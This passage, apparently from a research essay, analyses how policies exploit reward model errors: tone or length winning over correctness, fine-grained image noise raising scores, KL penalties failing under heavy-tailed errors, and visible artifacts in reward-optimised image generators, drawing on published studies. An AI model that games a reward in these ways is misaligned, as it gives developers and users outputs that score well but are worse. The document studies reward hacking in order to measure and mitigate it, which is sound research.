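Frequency can also mean how often a word occurs in the training data, which is a third meaning in addition to the two in earlier sections. Frequency in this sense has no fixed relation to sensitivity. For a common word like "the", a score that rises slightly with each occurrence has low sensitivity, while a score that depends on whether the number of occurrences is odd or even is as sensitive as parity. Both kinds of score are also possible for rare words.

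A rare token appears in so few training comparisons that a reward model can give it a high score by accident. A bias towards low sensitivity isn't needed to explain this error.

### What to expect from a language reward model

Politeness, length, confident wording and bullet points are cues spread over a whole answer, so a network can measure them by adding up small contributions from many tokens. Such a sum has low degree and low sensitivity, and it uses the simple statistics that networks learn first. If these cues correlate with people's choices, a reward model should learn them early.

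Correctness in proofs, calculations and programs can depend on a single symbol and still have low average sensitivity. Almost every string of symbols is not a valid proof and still isn't one after a single change, so the average over all strings is close to zero. The average is also close to zero for a function that outputs "yes" only if all of its input bits are 1, which Altabaa and colleagues' transformers learned without difficulty. Since a proof is valid only if every step is valid, a network that could check each step should therefore be able to combine the results.

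The difficult steps should be those that depend on many symbols jointly. An everyday example is finding the sign of a product, which depends on the parity of the number of negative factors. Such steps matter more for a reward model than in an average over all strings, because a reward model compares plausible answers, many of which are one slip away from being right or wrong.

### Two answers that differ by one sign

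Suppose a user asks a chatbot to expand (x − 3)². Answer A explains the method in 200 tokens and ends with x² − 6x + 9, which is correct. Answer B is identical except that it ends with x² + 6x + 9.

A hypothetical reward model gives each token a value between −1 and 1 and scores an answer at ten times the average value. Changing one token in a 200-token answer can move this score by at most 10 × 2/200 = 0.1. If a correct answer A and a wrong answer B differ only in that token, A leads by at most 0.1, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the model prefers A with a probability of at most 52.5%. If the policy then rewrites B in a warmer tone that raises its average value by 0.2, B gains 2 points, and the model prefers B with a probability of at least 87%.

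Even the 0.1 is too high if questions about (x − 3)² and (x + 3)² are equally common. Minus is correct for the first and plus for the second, so the sign in the answer alone has no relation to correctness, and a model that scores tokens separately learns nothing from it. The model then gives A and B the same score, which is an over-smoothing error.

The missing information is in a pair of symbols, the sign in the question (q) and the sign in the answer (a), each written as +1 or −1. The answer is correct when the degree-two product q × a equals +1. Adding this product to the score with a weight of 1 puts answer A ahead by 2 points and raises its probability to 88%. Transformers can learn such a product, since those trained by Bhattamishra and colleagues learned a degree-four product among 40 bits. For this pair, the theory predicts that the reward model still learns the sign, but later than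 the tone.

Longer calculations are harder to learn. If a question asks for the product of ten numbers with varying signs, checking the sign of the answer takes a product of degree 11, because it involves the ten signs in the question and the one in the answer. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers did not reliably learn a random function of only five bits when those bits were hidden among 100. For parities, the computation needed for learning grows steeply with the number of relevant bits.

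Learning the check may also improve training performance only slightly. Suppose that 1% of comparisons depend on a sign and that the reward model gets 90% of the others right. Guessing on that 1% would lower its overall accuracy from 90% to 89.6%, a difference that a developer could easily miss.

A reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score has an easier task. It can multiply two signs at a time and record each result, so each step depends on only two signs. A standard reward model produces its score in a single pass, so it has to do the whole check at once.

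## Which errors of a reward model will an optimiser find?

The errors that matter most under optimisation are those that keep raising the score as an output moves further in some direction. An error too small to affect accuracy on ordinary outputs may supply most of the gain once a policy exploits it, while a steep error may add almost nothing to the score. Which errors are exploited also depends on the method of optimisation. In the two-feature model, gradient-following search gets 99% of its gain from fine detail, while picking the best of 100 ordinary outputs gets under 2% of its gain from it.

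### Too sensitive or too smooth

The distinction between over-sensitivity errors (such as a higher score for invisible grain) and over-smoothing errors (such as a wrong sign that doesn't lower the score) comes from work on image classifiers. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that can run backwards, from its internal activity to an image. They took one photograph's activity for the part that determines the class scores, took another photograph's activity for the rest, and ran the combination backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. A gradient search produced nearly the same result on an ordinary network. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which encourages a network to find enough evidence for the label but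 doesn't encourage it to use all of the evidence. The Bradley-Terry loss is a version of the same loss, so the argument should also apply to reward models.

Training a classifier to ignore small changes can make it ignore changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was proven to label 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the brightness range. But changes of that size can turn a 3 into a 5, which changes the correct answer. The classifier agreed with people on 63% of 100 images that an algorithm had altered within the limit, and on 12% of 50 images that a researcher had altered by hand. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reports that classifiers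 trained to resist small changes were more likely than undefended ones to keep their original answer when an attacker changed what the image showed.

An optimiser responds to the two errors differently. Over-sensitivity gives it a reason to change an output. Over-smoothing gives it no reason to move in any direction, but removes the cost of letting quality fall. Suppose a policy divides one unit of effort between accuracy and tone, and the true reward is √accuracy + √tone. An even split gives a true reward of 1.41. If the reward model measures only √tone, the policy does best by putting all its effort into tone. The score then rises from 0.71 to 1, while the true reward falls from 1.41 to 1. (In one experiment on text, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a policy improved on what its scoring criteria mostly rewarded, and slipped slightly on what they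 barely checked.)

### How a faint feature gains leverage

The two-feature model's final weights are 0.08 on the coarse feature and 1 on the fine feature. A one-unit increase in the fine feature therefore raises the score 12.5 times as much as a one-unit increase in the coarse feature, even though the fine feature explains only 1% of the variance in people's ratings.

Suppose an optimiser can change an output by a Euclidean distance of 1. The score rises most if each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so the fine feature moves by 0.997 and the coarse one by 0.080. The fine feature has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so this change moves it about ten standard deviations from its usual value, far outside the training data.

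By contrast, selecting outputs with high scores raises each part of the score in proportion to its variance. This follows from a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) for a score that is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts. If the policy's outputs vary as the training data did, the coarse part has a variance of 0.64 and the fine part 0.01, so the coarse part gains 64 times as much.

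The exact optimum under a KL penalty divides the gain in the same way. Multiplying a normal distribution by e^(score/τ) shifts each feature's mean by its weight times its variance, divided by τ. This table compares the three methods, with τ chosen to match the strength of best-of-100 selection.

| Method | Change in coarse feature | Change in fine feature | Share of gain from fine feature |
|---|---|---|---|
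| Gradient, total distance of 1 | 0.008 standard deviations | 10 standard deviations | 99.4% |
| Best of 100 | 2.5 standard deviations | 0.3 standard deviations | 1.5% |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.32 | 2.5 standard deviations | 0.3 standard deviations | 1.5% |

The protection in the last two rows depends on the policy's outputs. If the fine feature varied ten times as much in the policy's pictures as in the pictures that people rated, its part of the score would have a variance of 1 and supply 61% of the gain. Even best-of-n selection could therefore exploit this weakness if the generator produced unusual grain. The first row is idealised, because gradient methods usually change a generator's weights rather than the picture itself, so they can add only detail that the generator can learn to produce.

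Using the fine feature is an error only if changing it doesn't improve the output. Gao and colleagues discuss features that predict quality because both have a common cause. For example, careful photographers may choose better subjects and use sharper lenses. Sharpness then predicts people's ratings, but sharpening a dull picture won't make its subject more interesting.

### Steep errors and long ones

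Suppose an output has one adjustable property x, and its true reward equals x. The reward model adds a small, fast wave:

score = x + a sin(ωx), with a = 0.01 and ω = 1,000

The mean squared error is a²/2, or 0.00005, which would be hard to notice in a test. But the slope of the error is aω cos(ωx), which reaches 10, while the true reward has a slope of only 1. At 47% of points, the score falls as x rises, so the gradient points the wrong way. An optimiser that follows it in tiny steps stops at the nearest crest of the wave, less than 0.0063 away. The error can raise the score by at most 0.02, the distance from trough to crest. A method that just compares the scores of two outputs can misrank them only if their true rewards differ by less than 0.02. An error like this can stall a gradient search, but it offers little to exploit.

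An error with a gentle slope can add much more to the reward. Let z be a property unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose an error of 0.00707z replaces the wave. The mean squared error is still 0.00005, and the slope is about 1,400 times gentler than the wave's steepest slope. Raising z by three standard deviations adds slightly more than 0.02, and the error keeps growing as long as the policy can raise z.

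Many small waves can also add up. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in an ordinary colour image contributes its own wave, with amplitude a = 0.0000258. The total mean squared error is again 0.00005, but if every wave is at its crest, they add about 3.9 to the score. Reaching the crests requires changing each number by at most 0.0031, slightly less than one 8-bit step. The altered panda shows the same effect.

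All three errors would have the same mean squared error in a test on ordinary outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the related point that, for language models, the outcome depends on the reward model's accuracy among the best answers, not on its average error.

Spectral bias favours smooth functions, so it discourages the fast wave, which adds little to the score, but not the linear error, which can add a lot.

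Steepness is still a useful warning sign when the true reward is known to change slowly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proves that if similar outputs always have similar true rewards, a policy that often produces similar outputs with very different scores must be in a region where the reward model is inaccurate. Kim and Sim found that images where the score was steeper tended to get lower ratings from two other preference models. But Ackermann and colleagues note that their result doesn't cover regions where the score is flat and wrong, and that distance between texts is hard to define. Two calculations that differ by one sign are close by most measures, but their true rewards should differ sharply.

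### What an optimiser can reach

Mainly a gradient search can exploit the 150,528 small waves. For random variants of an image, the waves mostly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of 0.007. The best of 1,000 such variants would gain only about 0.02 from the error, compared with up to 3.9 for the gradient search. Reinforcement learning can do better than a single round of selection because each update builds on earlier improvements, but it still needs outputs along the way that score better than their neighbours.

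The policy's starting distribution also limits which errors an optimiser will find. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the best policy under a KL penalty depends on each output's original probability as well as its score. At τ = 0.1, an output that was originally 10²⁰ times less likely than another must score 4.6 points higher to become equally likely, and an output that had zero probability can never appear.

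In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a gradient-guided search to find token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, while ordinary answers from a Llama chat model averaged 0.33. But the chat model would produce that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340). If a policy used it in just 1% of its answers, its KL from the chat model would be 13.35, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would result in the same KL. The search found a real weakness, but training with a KL penalty would give a policy little incentive to exploit it.

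### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of optimising a policy for too long against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its labels, optimised policies against the small models, and scored those policies with the large one. The large model's score, which they called the gold reward, rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

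They described the curves in terms of d = √KL, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n selection, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The curves were

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 candidates. At d = 4, or about 24 million candidates, the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

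Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs that are unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. This is a long, gentle error of the kind described above. Independent random errors can't explain the fall, because if the score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting higher scores would always raise the true reward, though by less than the score rises.

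Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell less. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that policies trained against written scoring criteria show a similar rise and fall on tasks unlike the training tasks.

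Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the policy may use. They derived this from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. To test it, they used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the judge, trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selected among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gain closely followed √(log M), even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. (A formula with log M fitted almost as well, while M and √M fitted much worse.)

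Over that range, the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, but √(log M) grows by only 40%. Collecting more data of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimise. The theory also implies that developers should let KL grow only about as fast as log M, since a larger KL brings no further real gain and more risk of exploitation.

### When a KL penalty fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Ackermann and colleagues report that some recent language models were trained without the penalty on tasks where fixed rules check the answer. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. These results are compatible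 if the penalty helps mainly by keeping the policy from moving too far from its starting point, which a developer could also do by stopping training in time.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then normally occurs once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such errors once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by about 1.5, with a KL of only 0.013. Producing errors above a million once in a million outputs raises the average by the same amount, with a KL of only 0.00003. By using even larger and rarer errors, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so their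 true quality hardly improves. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase of 1.5 would require a KL of at least 1.1.

The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have heavy-tailed scores. Most of the score distributions, for both random token sequences and a chat model's answers, looked roughly normal, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. However, they could search only a tiny part of all possible texts. Heavy tails also have no necessary connection to spectral bias or fine detail. A linear error along a normally distributed feature is normally distributed, however fine the feature, so a KL penalty can limit it.

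*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy more heavily for making a rare output much more common. In the example above, Rényi divergence of order 2 is 6.9 for the policy that uses errors above 1,000 and 13.8 for the one that uses errors above a million, so the penalty now increases further into the tail. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that limits the score instead, by using the probability of beating a reference answer as the reward, which can never exceed 1. This removes extreme rewards, but an overrated answer still ranks above a better one.

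Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty eventually makes the true reward arbitrarily high. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of the true reward.

They give an example in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers without error, but its errors on middling answers (those within one standard deviation of the average) have a standard deviation of 2. A very high score almost always belongs to a middling answer with a large error, because errors that large are much more common than answers that good. Stronger selection can't raise the typical quality of the chosen answers above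 the middling range, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

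## Does optimising images against a reward model fill them with invisible detail?

Optimising images against a reward model can fill them with fine noise, but most reported failures are easy to see, such as garish colours and distorted objects. The evidence that fine detail raises the scores consists mainly of example images and rising scores, and researchers have rarely measured spatial frequency. How the images change depends on the search method and on the image generator, which produces broad changes more readily than fine ones.

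### What image reward models are built from

PickScore and HPSv2, two common image reward models, start from CLIP and learn from people's choices between pictures. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes PickScore as a CLIP-based network that scores a picture together with its prompt and learns through the Bradley-Terry loss. The Aesthetic Score comes from a small network that estimates how attractive a picture is from CLIP's internal features. ImageReward also learns from human preferences but builds on BLIP, another network trained on images and text.

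These models vary in how well they predict what people like. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on two collections of human choices. CLIP without preference training agreed with people 60% of the time and HPS 73%, while two newer models, ICT and HP, reached about 88%. Ba and colleagues argue that the less accurate models are easier to exploit, because a generator can raise their scores quickly by exaggerating a superficial feature.

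### Fine noise and a rising PickScore

If a diffusion model adds no further randomness while denoising, the same starting noise always gives the same picture, so one can raise the picture's reward by changing the noise instead of the model's weights. Direct noise optimisation (DNO), a method from 2024, does this using the gradient of the reward with respect to the starting noise.

*Spectral Evolution Search* shows four pictures from the generator SDXL that DNO optimised against PickScore. In one example, the score rose from 21.81 to 25.07 in 30 steps. If these figures are on the scale that the Bradley-Terry formula uses, PickScore would predict that 96% of people prefer the last picture to the first. The other three gained between 3.0 and 3.8 points. As the scores rose, unnatural noise spread through the textured parts of the pictures until they were visibly corrupted. DNO's penalty, which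 is meant to keep the starting noise statistically ordinary, did not prevent this.

The paper's explanation is that reward models are hypersensitive to non-robust high-frequency features, so following the gradient produces fine noise sooner than better content. That may be right, and it agrees with the earlier calculation of how much a faint feature can affect the score. But the evidence is a set of pictures with their scores. The researchers did not measure the power spectrum before and after optimisation or check where the extra points came from. One test would be to filter the finest waves out of the final picture and score it again. If the score dropped back to about 22, fine detail was responsible for the gain. If it stayed near 25, DNO had also made a broader change, such as one in colour or contrast.

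### What the generator lets through

*Spectral Evolution Search* is mainly about the generator, which damps fine changes to its starting noise. Until a wave emerges from the noise, each denoising step shrinks any change made to it at the start. Broad waves are strong in images, so they emerge early, and the starting noise largely determines them. Fine waves emerge late, so changes to them shrink over more steps.

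If the power of the images falls as 1/f^β with spatial frequency f, the paper derives that a small change at frequency f reaches the picture with a strength proportional to

f^(−β/2)

The researchers measured β at about 1.29 for the compressed version of the image that SDXL works on. A change ten times finer should therefore have about 23% of the effect. When they measured the effect directly in eight frequency bands, averaged over 100 prompts, it fell steadily as frequency rose.

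The search method that gives the paper its name uses this result. It splits the starting noise into coarse and fine parts, freezes the fine parts, and searches only the coarse ones, which make up 1/256 of the numbers in the noise. Each round, it generates a batch of pictures, keeps the best-scoring ones, and draws the next batch from noise similar to theirs, without using gradients. The researchers compared four versions of the search on the Aesthetic Score, with a limit of 200 pictures.

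| Part of the starting noise searched | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|
| Coarse | 6.49 |
| All | 5.96 |
| Fine | 5.84 |
| Random subset of directions, as many as in the coarse part | 5.66 |

Ordinary SDXL pictures averaged 5.22 in the paper's main comparison. The last row of the table rules out the explanation that the coarse search did better just because it had fewer numbers to adjust.

The experiment varied the frequency of the starting noise, and fine changes to that noise barely affect the picture. A search that tries them wastes most of its budget even if the reward model would react strongly to fine detail in the picture itself, so this table doesn't show that reward models are insensitive to fine detail.

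The damping also makes the DNO result harder to explain. The gradient passes back through the same generator, so by the same theory its fine components should shrink too. Perhaps the reward model is so sensitive to fine detail that the gradient favours such detail even after damping. Or the theory may stop applying, because it describes small changes to ordinary noise, while DNO can push the noise into patterns that were absent from the generator's training.

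Freezing the fine noise does not rule out high-frequency adversarial examples, although the paper says it "physically precludes" them. A generator can draw fur or foliage from coarse noise, so searching over only the coarse noise still affects fine detail in the picture. The better argument for the method is that the noise stays half-random and ordinary-looking, so the generator might have produced the resulting pictures anyway.

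### Checking one reward model with another

The researchers checked whether their search exploited the reward models by optimising one of five scores at a time and measuring the other four. Their method generally beat its competitors on those as well. This is reassuring, but four of the five scores (CLIP's own, PickScore, HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score) build on CLIP, so a pattern that distorts CLIP's features could raise several of them together.

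Checking a run against only one other reward model can be misleading, as results from Ba and colleagues show. They trained a generator against the CLIP score alone and tracked three other reward models. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and ICT, which also reflects how well a picture matches its prompt, had risen by 6.2%. HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Someone who checked only ICT would have thought the run was successful. The gain in ICT may be real, since a picture can match its prompt better and still look worse. HPS fell even though it also builds on CLIP, so models with a shared base do not necessarily fail together. A rise in the score of a closely related model is weak evidence that the images have improved, though a drop in a second model's score is useful evidence of a problem.

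Averages can also hide scores that fell, so Ba and colleagues count the share of pictures that improve on all four reward models at once. With the training method they designed to achieve this, the share was 17%. It would have been about 6% if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others.

### Steep scores and how to flatten them

Kim and Sim approach the same problem through the steepness of the reward, which they call sharpness. For a picture x and a small distance ρ, it is

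sharpness = r(x) − (lowest score of any image within distance ρ of x)

averaged over many pictures. In practice they estimate the lowest score by taking one step of length ρ down the gradient. They trained the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2 with DRaFT, the gradient method of Clark and colleagues. As training proceeded, they compared the sharpness of HPSv2 with PickScore and ImageReward, which served as substitutes for human judgement. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward.

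These correlations are consistent with a generator exploiting steep regions of the reward, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. PickScore is also related to HPSv2, so it is not a fully independent check, and nobody rated the images in this comparison.

Sharpness also doesn't measure spatial frequency. Two scores for a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels can have the same sharpness even though one depends on the broadest pattern in the image and the other on the finest. The first adds up the brightness of all pixels. The second is the checkerboard score from earlier, which adds the white squares and subtracts the black ones. Both have a sharpness of 2.24 at ρ = 0.01, because they respond equally strongly to each pixel.

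To counter this, Kim and Sim train the generator on the lowest score among an image's close neighbours instead of the image's own score, so an image gets a high reward only if its neighbours do too. They apply the same idea to the generator's weights, shifting them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before each update. Neither step requires retraining the reward model.

The largest improvement was for AlignProp, a training method. On one set of prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an HPSv2 score of about 24 before training. Plain AlignProp raised it to about 25, and AlignProp with the remedy raised it to 32. The remedy also raised ImageReward from 0.03 to 0.53, and PickScore, which plain AlignProp had slightly lowered, ended above its starting value. Plain AlignProp barely raised its target score, so it cannot have been exploiting HPSv2 very successfully. Part of the gain therefore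 probably comes from training that worked better, rather than from preventing reward hacking. For ReFL, a stronger method, the remedy raised the HPSv2 score by less than 1 point and PickScore by 0.17.

A small study with 17 people supported the remedy, though Kim and Sim consider it too small for firm conclusions. They also used FID, a standard distance between two sets of images, to measure how far the pictures had moved from the original generator's. The remedy reduced this distance from 76 to 49 for ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 for another method, DRTune, so it does not work simply by keeping the pictures close to the original generator's.

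The part of the remedy that acts on pictures can flatten a narrow spike in the reward, but it has no effect on a steady slope, even one that depends entirely on invisible grain. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, as the checkerboard score is, the lowest score within distance ρ of a picture is that picture's score minus a constant that is the same for every picture. Subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged, so the generator learns exactly what it would have learned without the remedy.

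The distances are also tiny. The best value of ρ was 0.01, in tests on pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If that is the length of the change over the whole picture, as the formula states, a typical colour value moves by several hundred times less than one 8-bit step, so saving the picture as an ordinary file would erase the change. The remedy can then matter only if the slope of the reward varies within that distance, which would suggest that the function has extremely fine wrinkles.

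### Failures that anyone can see

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* gives the clearest catalogue of what goes wrong. The paper uses reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and generates images. The rewards are an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether picture and prompt match, HPS, and HPS combined with the detector.

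Each reward changed the images in a different way. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and then oversaturated, unrealistic colours. Several of the tracked scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The detector and the prompt-matching model led to simple scenes with one central object. Under every reward, including the combination, the researchers also found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head.

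They assembled 202 pairs of pictures to find out why training did not remove such faults. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, and one had obvious artifacts.

| Reward model | Scored the clean picture higher | Tie | Scored the flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
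| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The detector and the prompt-matching model gave most pairs identical scores, which is an over-smoothing error. HPS did little better than chance, and the Aesthetic Score gave the flawed picture the higher score more often than the clean one. A generator trained on any of these rewards gets little or no penalty for drawing an extra limb, and this can be explained without any sensitivity to invisible detail.

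ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the researchers' own addition. They ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of the answer "no" as a reward. An automatic procedure refined the question's wording using about 200 labelled pictures. The refined question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors.

Adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards made pictures more realistic, as judged by GPT-4o. For the 7-billion-weight version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, while training on HPS with ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. Adding ArtifactReward also lowered the aesthetics rating from 0.65 to 0.58, still above the original model's 0.55. For the weaker 1-billion-weight version, training on HPS alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. Whether optimisation does harm therefore depends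 partly on how good the generator was beforehand.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar list for image generators: oversaturated colours, artificial textures, geometric distortion and high-frequency grid patterns. The grids do not count as undetectable, because people noticed them.

Researchers found all these failures by looking at pictures, so they would have missed any pattern that people can't see. ArtifactReward may also miss such patterns, because it was trained on artifacts that people could label. These reports show that visible failures are common, but invisible ones could be common too.

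### Does following the gradient make it worse?

In the two-feature model, fine detail provides nearly all the gain from gradient search but almost none of the gain from selecting among ordinary outputs. Gradient methods should therefore add more invisible detail than methods that use only scores. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does describe reinforcement learning as less susceptible to over-optimisation than other methods, but needing more samples. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* mentions another team's hypothesis that direct access to the reward's gradient explains the difference.

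A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning raises the score more slowly and so exploits all of the reward model's flaws less in a given time. A fair comparison has to stop each method at the same score. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods at equal Aesthetic Scores and reported that its own method kept more fidelity and diversity. Even at equal scores, a loss of fidelity doesn't show whether the damage was in broad patterns or fine ones.

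Yan and colleagues also offer a reason to expect fine detail from some methods. Late in the denoising process the layout of a picture is nearly fixed, so further pressure from the reward mostly amplifies local detail. They associate this with repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. The version of DRaFT that Kim and Sim used sends the gradient back through the last denoising step only, where by this argument little but local detail can still change. (The same weights act at every step, however, so an update made for the sake of detail can also alter the layout.)

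Gradients do not always lead to hacking. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained a small add-on network that adjusts the starting noise while the generator's own weights stay fixed. Training maximises

average reward − ½ × average of (length of the adjustment)²

The second term approximates the KL divergence between the adjusted noise and ordinary noise, provided that the add-on network's output changes only slowly as its input changes. By the data processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same fixed generator cannot increase the divergence between them. Limiting the divergence in the noise therefore also limits the divergence between the resulting images and the generator's ordinary images.

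Eyring and colleagues tested a toy reward that scored pictures by how much red exceeded the average of green and blue. When they fine-tuned the generator directly on this score, it stopped producing natural-looking images. Training the add-on network instead also made pictures redder, but they remained recognisable and lost little quality as measured by ImageReward. Redness is a broad, highly visible feature, so the runaway optimisation did not depend on fine detail.

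They then used four real rewards together: PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and a CLIP score. As an outside check, they used GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right number, colour and position.

| Generator: SANA-Sprint | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Direct fine-tuning on the rewards | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Noise hypernetwork | 0.75 | 0.77 |

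Both kinds of training followed gradients of the same rewards, but only one made the pictures worse on this test. A third method, ReNO, optimises the noise separately for each picture, as DNO does, and reached 0.81 with the one-step generator. This makes gradients and per-picture search less likely explanations for DNO's failure. ReNO used four rewards while DNO used only PickScore, and their generators and penalties also differed, so these studies don't show which difference was decisive.

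The strength of the KL penalty matters. Manujith and colleagues blend the predictions of an original generator and a preference-trained one at every denoising step, giving the trained one a weight λ. Setting λ to 2 imitates training with half the KL penalty. As λ rose above 1, images began to lose quality and show artifacts like those of reward hacking, although the extrapolation itself may have caused some of the damage.

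### Hidden codes, sharpened video and coarse-to-fine search

CycleGAN, which has no reward model, provides better evidence that optimisation can hide useful information in fine detail. It is a pair of networks that translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps. In training, the second network has to reconstruct the original photograph from the first network's map. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that the reconstructions contained details, such as features on rooftops, that the map did not appear to show. The first network had encoded them in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern, and the second had learned to decode it.

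Researchers can see the whole mechanism in this case, although a casual viewer would barely notice the pattern. Hidden detail helped the networks meet their training target, so gradient descent produced it. An important difference from reward hacking is that both CycleGAN networks were learning, so they could develop a code together. A reward model normally stays fixed while the generator trains, so the generator can exploit only the reward model's existing sensitivities.

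Netflix developed the video metric VMAF to predict how viewers would rate a compressed video compared with the original. Sharpening a video or increasing its contrast before compression can raise its VMAF score without improving the compression. Netflix later released a variant that gives no credit for such enhancement. Sharpening is a cruder use of fine detail, since it strengthens high spatial frequencies in a way that viewers can often see and some like. That makes it a legible but unnoticed feature, and whether it counts as cheating depends on whether the score is supposed to measure attractive video or faithful compression.

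Fort and Whitaker's *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) bears most directly on whether the reward model causes fine noise. They used gradients to change an image until CLIP matched it to a chosen caption, with no image generator. Optimising the pixels directly typically produces something close to noise. Fort and Whitaker instead built the image as a sum of layers at several resolutions, from very coarse to full size, and optimised all the layers together. The results looked like natural pictures of the subject.

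The layers help because they make broad changes grow faster than fine detail. Suppose an image is the sum of a full-size layer and a coarser layer, in which each number adjusts the brightness of a block of 4 by 4 pixels. If the gradient is the same for all 16 pixels in a block, the full-size layer brightens each pixel by one unit. The gradient for the coarse number is the sum of the 16 pixel gradients, so the coarse layer brightens each pixel by another 16 units. The block therefore brightens 17 times as fast as it would with the full-size layer alone. If the gradient forms a checkerboard within the block, the 16 pixel gradients sum to zero in the coarse layer, and the pattern grows at its ordinary speed.

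The layers only make the search add broad patterns earlier, much as high variance makes a network learn a pattern earlier. CLIP remains just as sensitive to fine patterns, so a search that ran for long enough could still add them.

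## Does optimising text against a reward model lead to features people cannot read?

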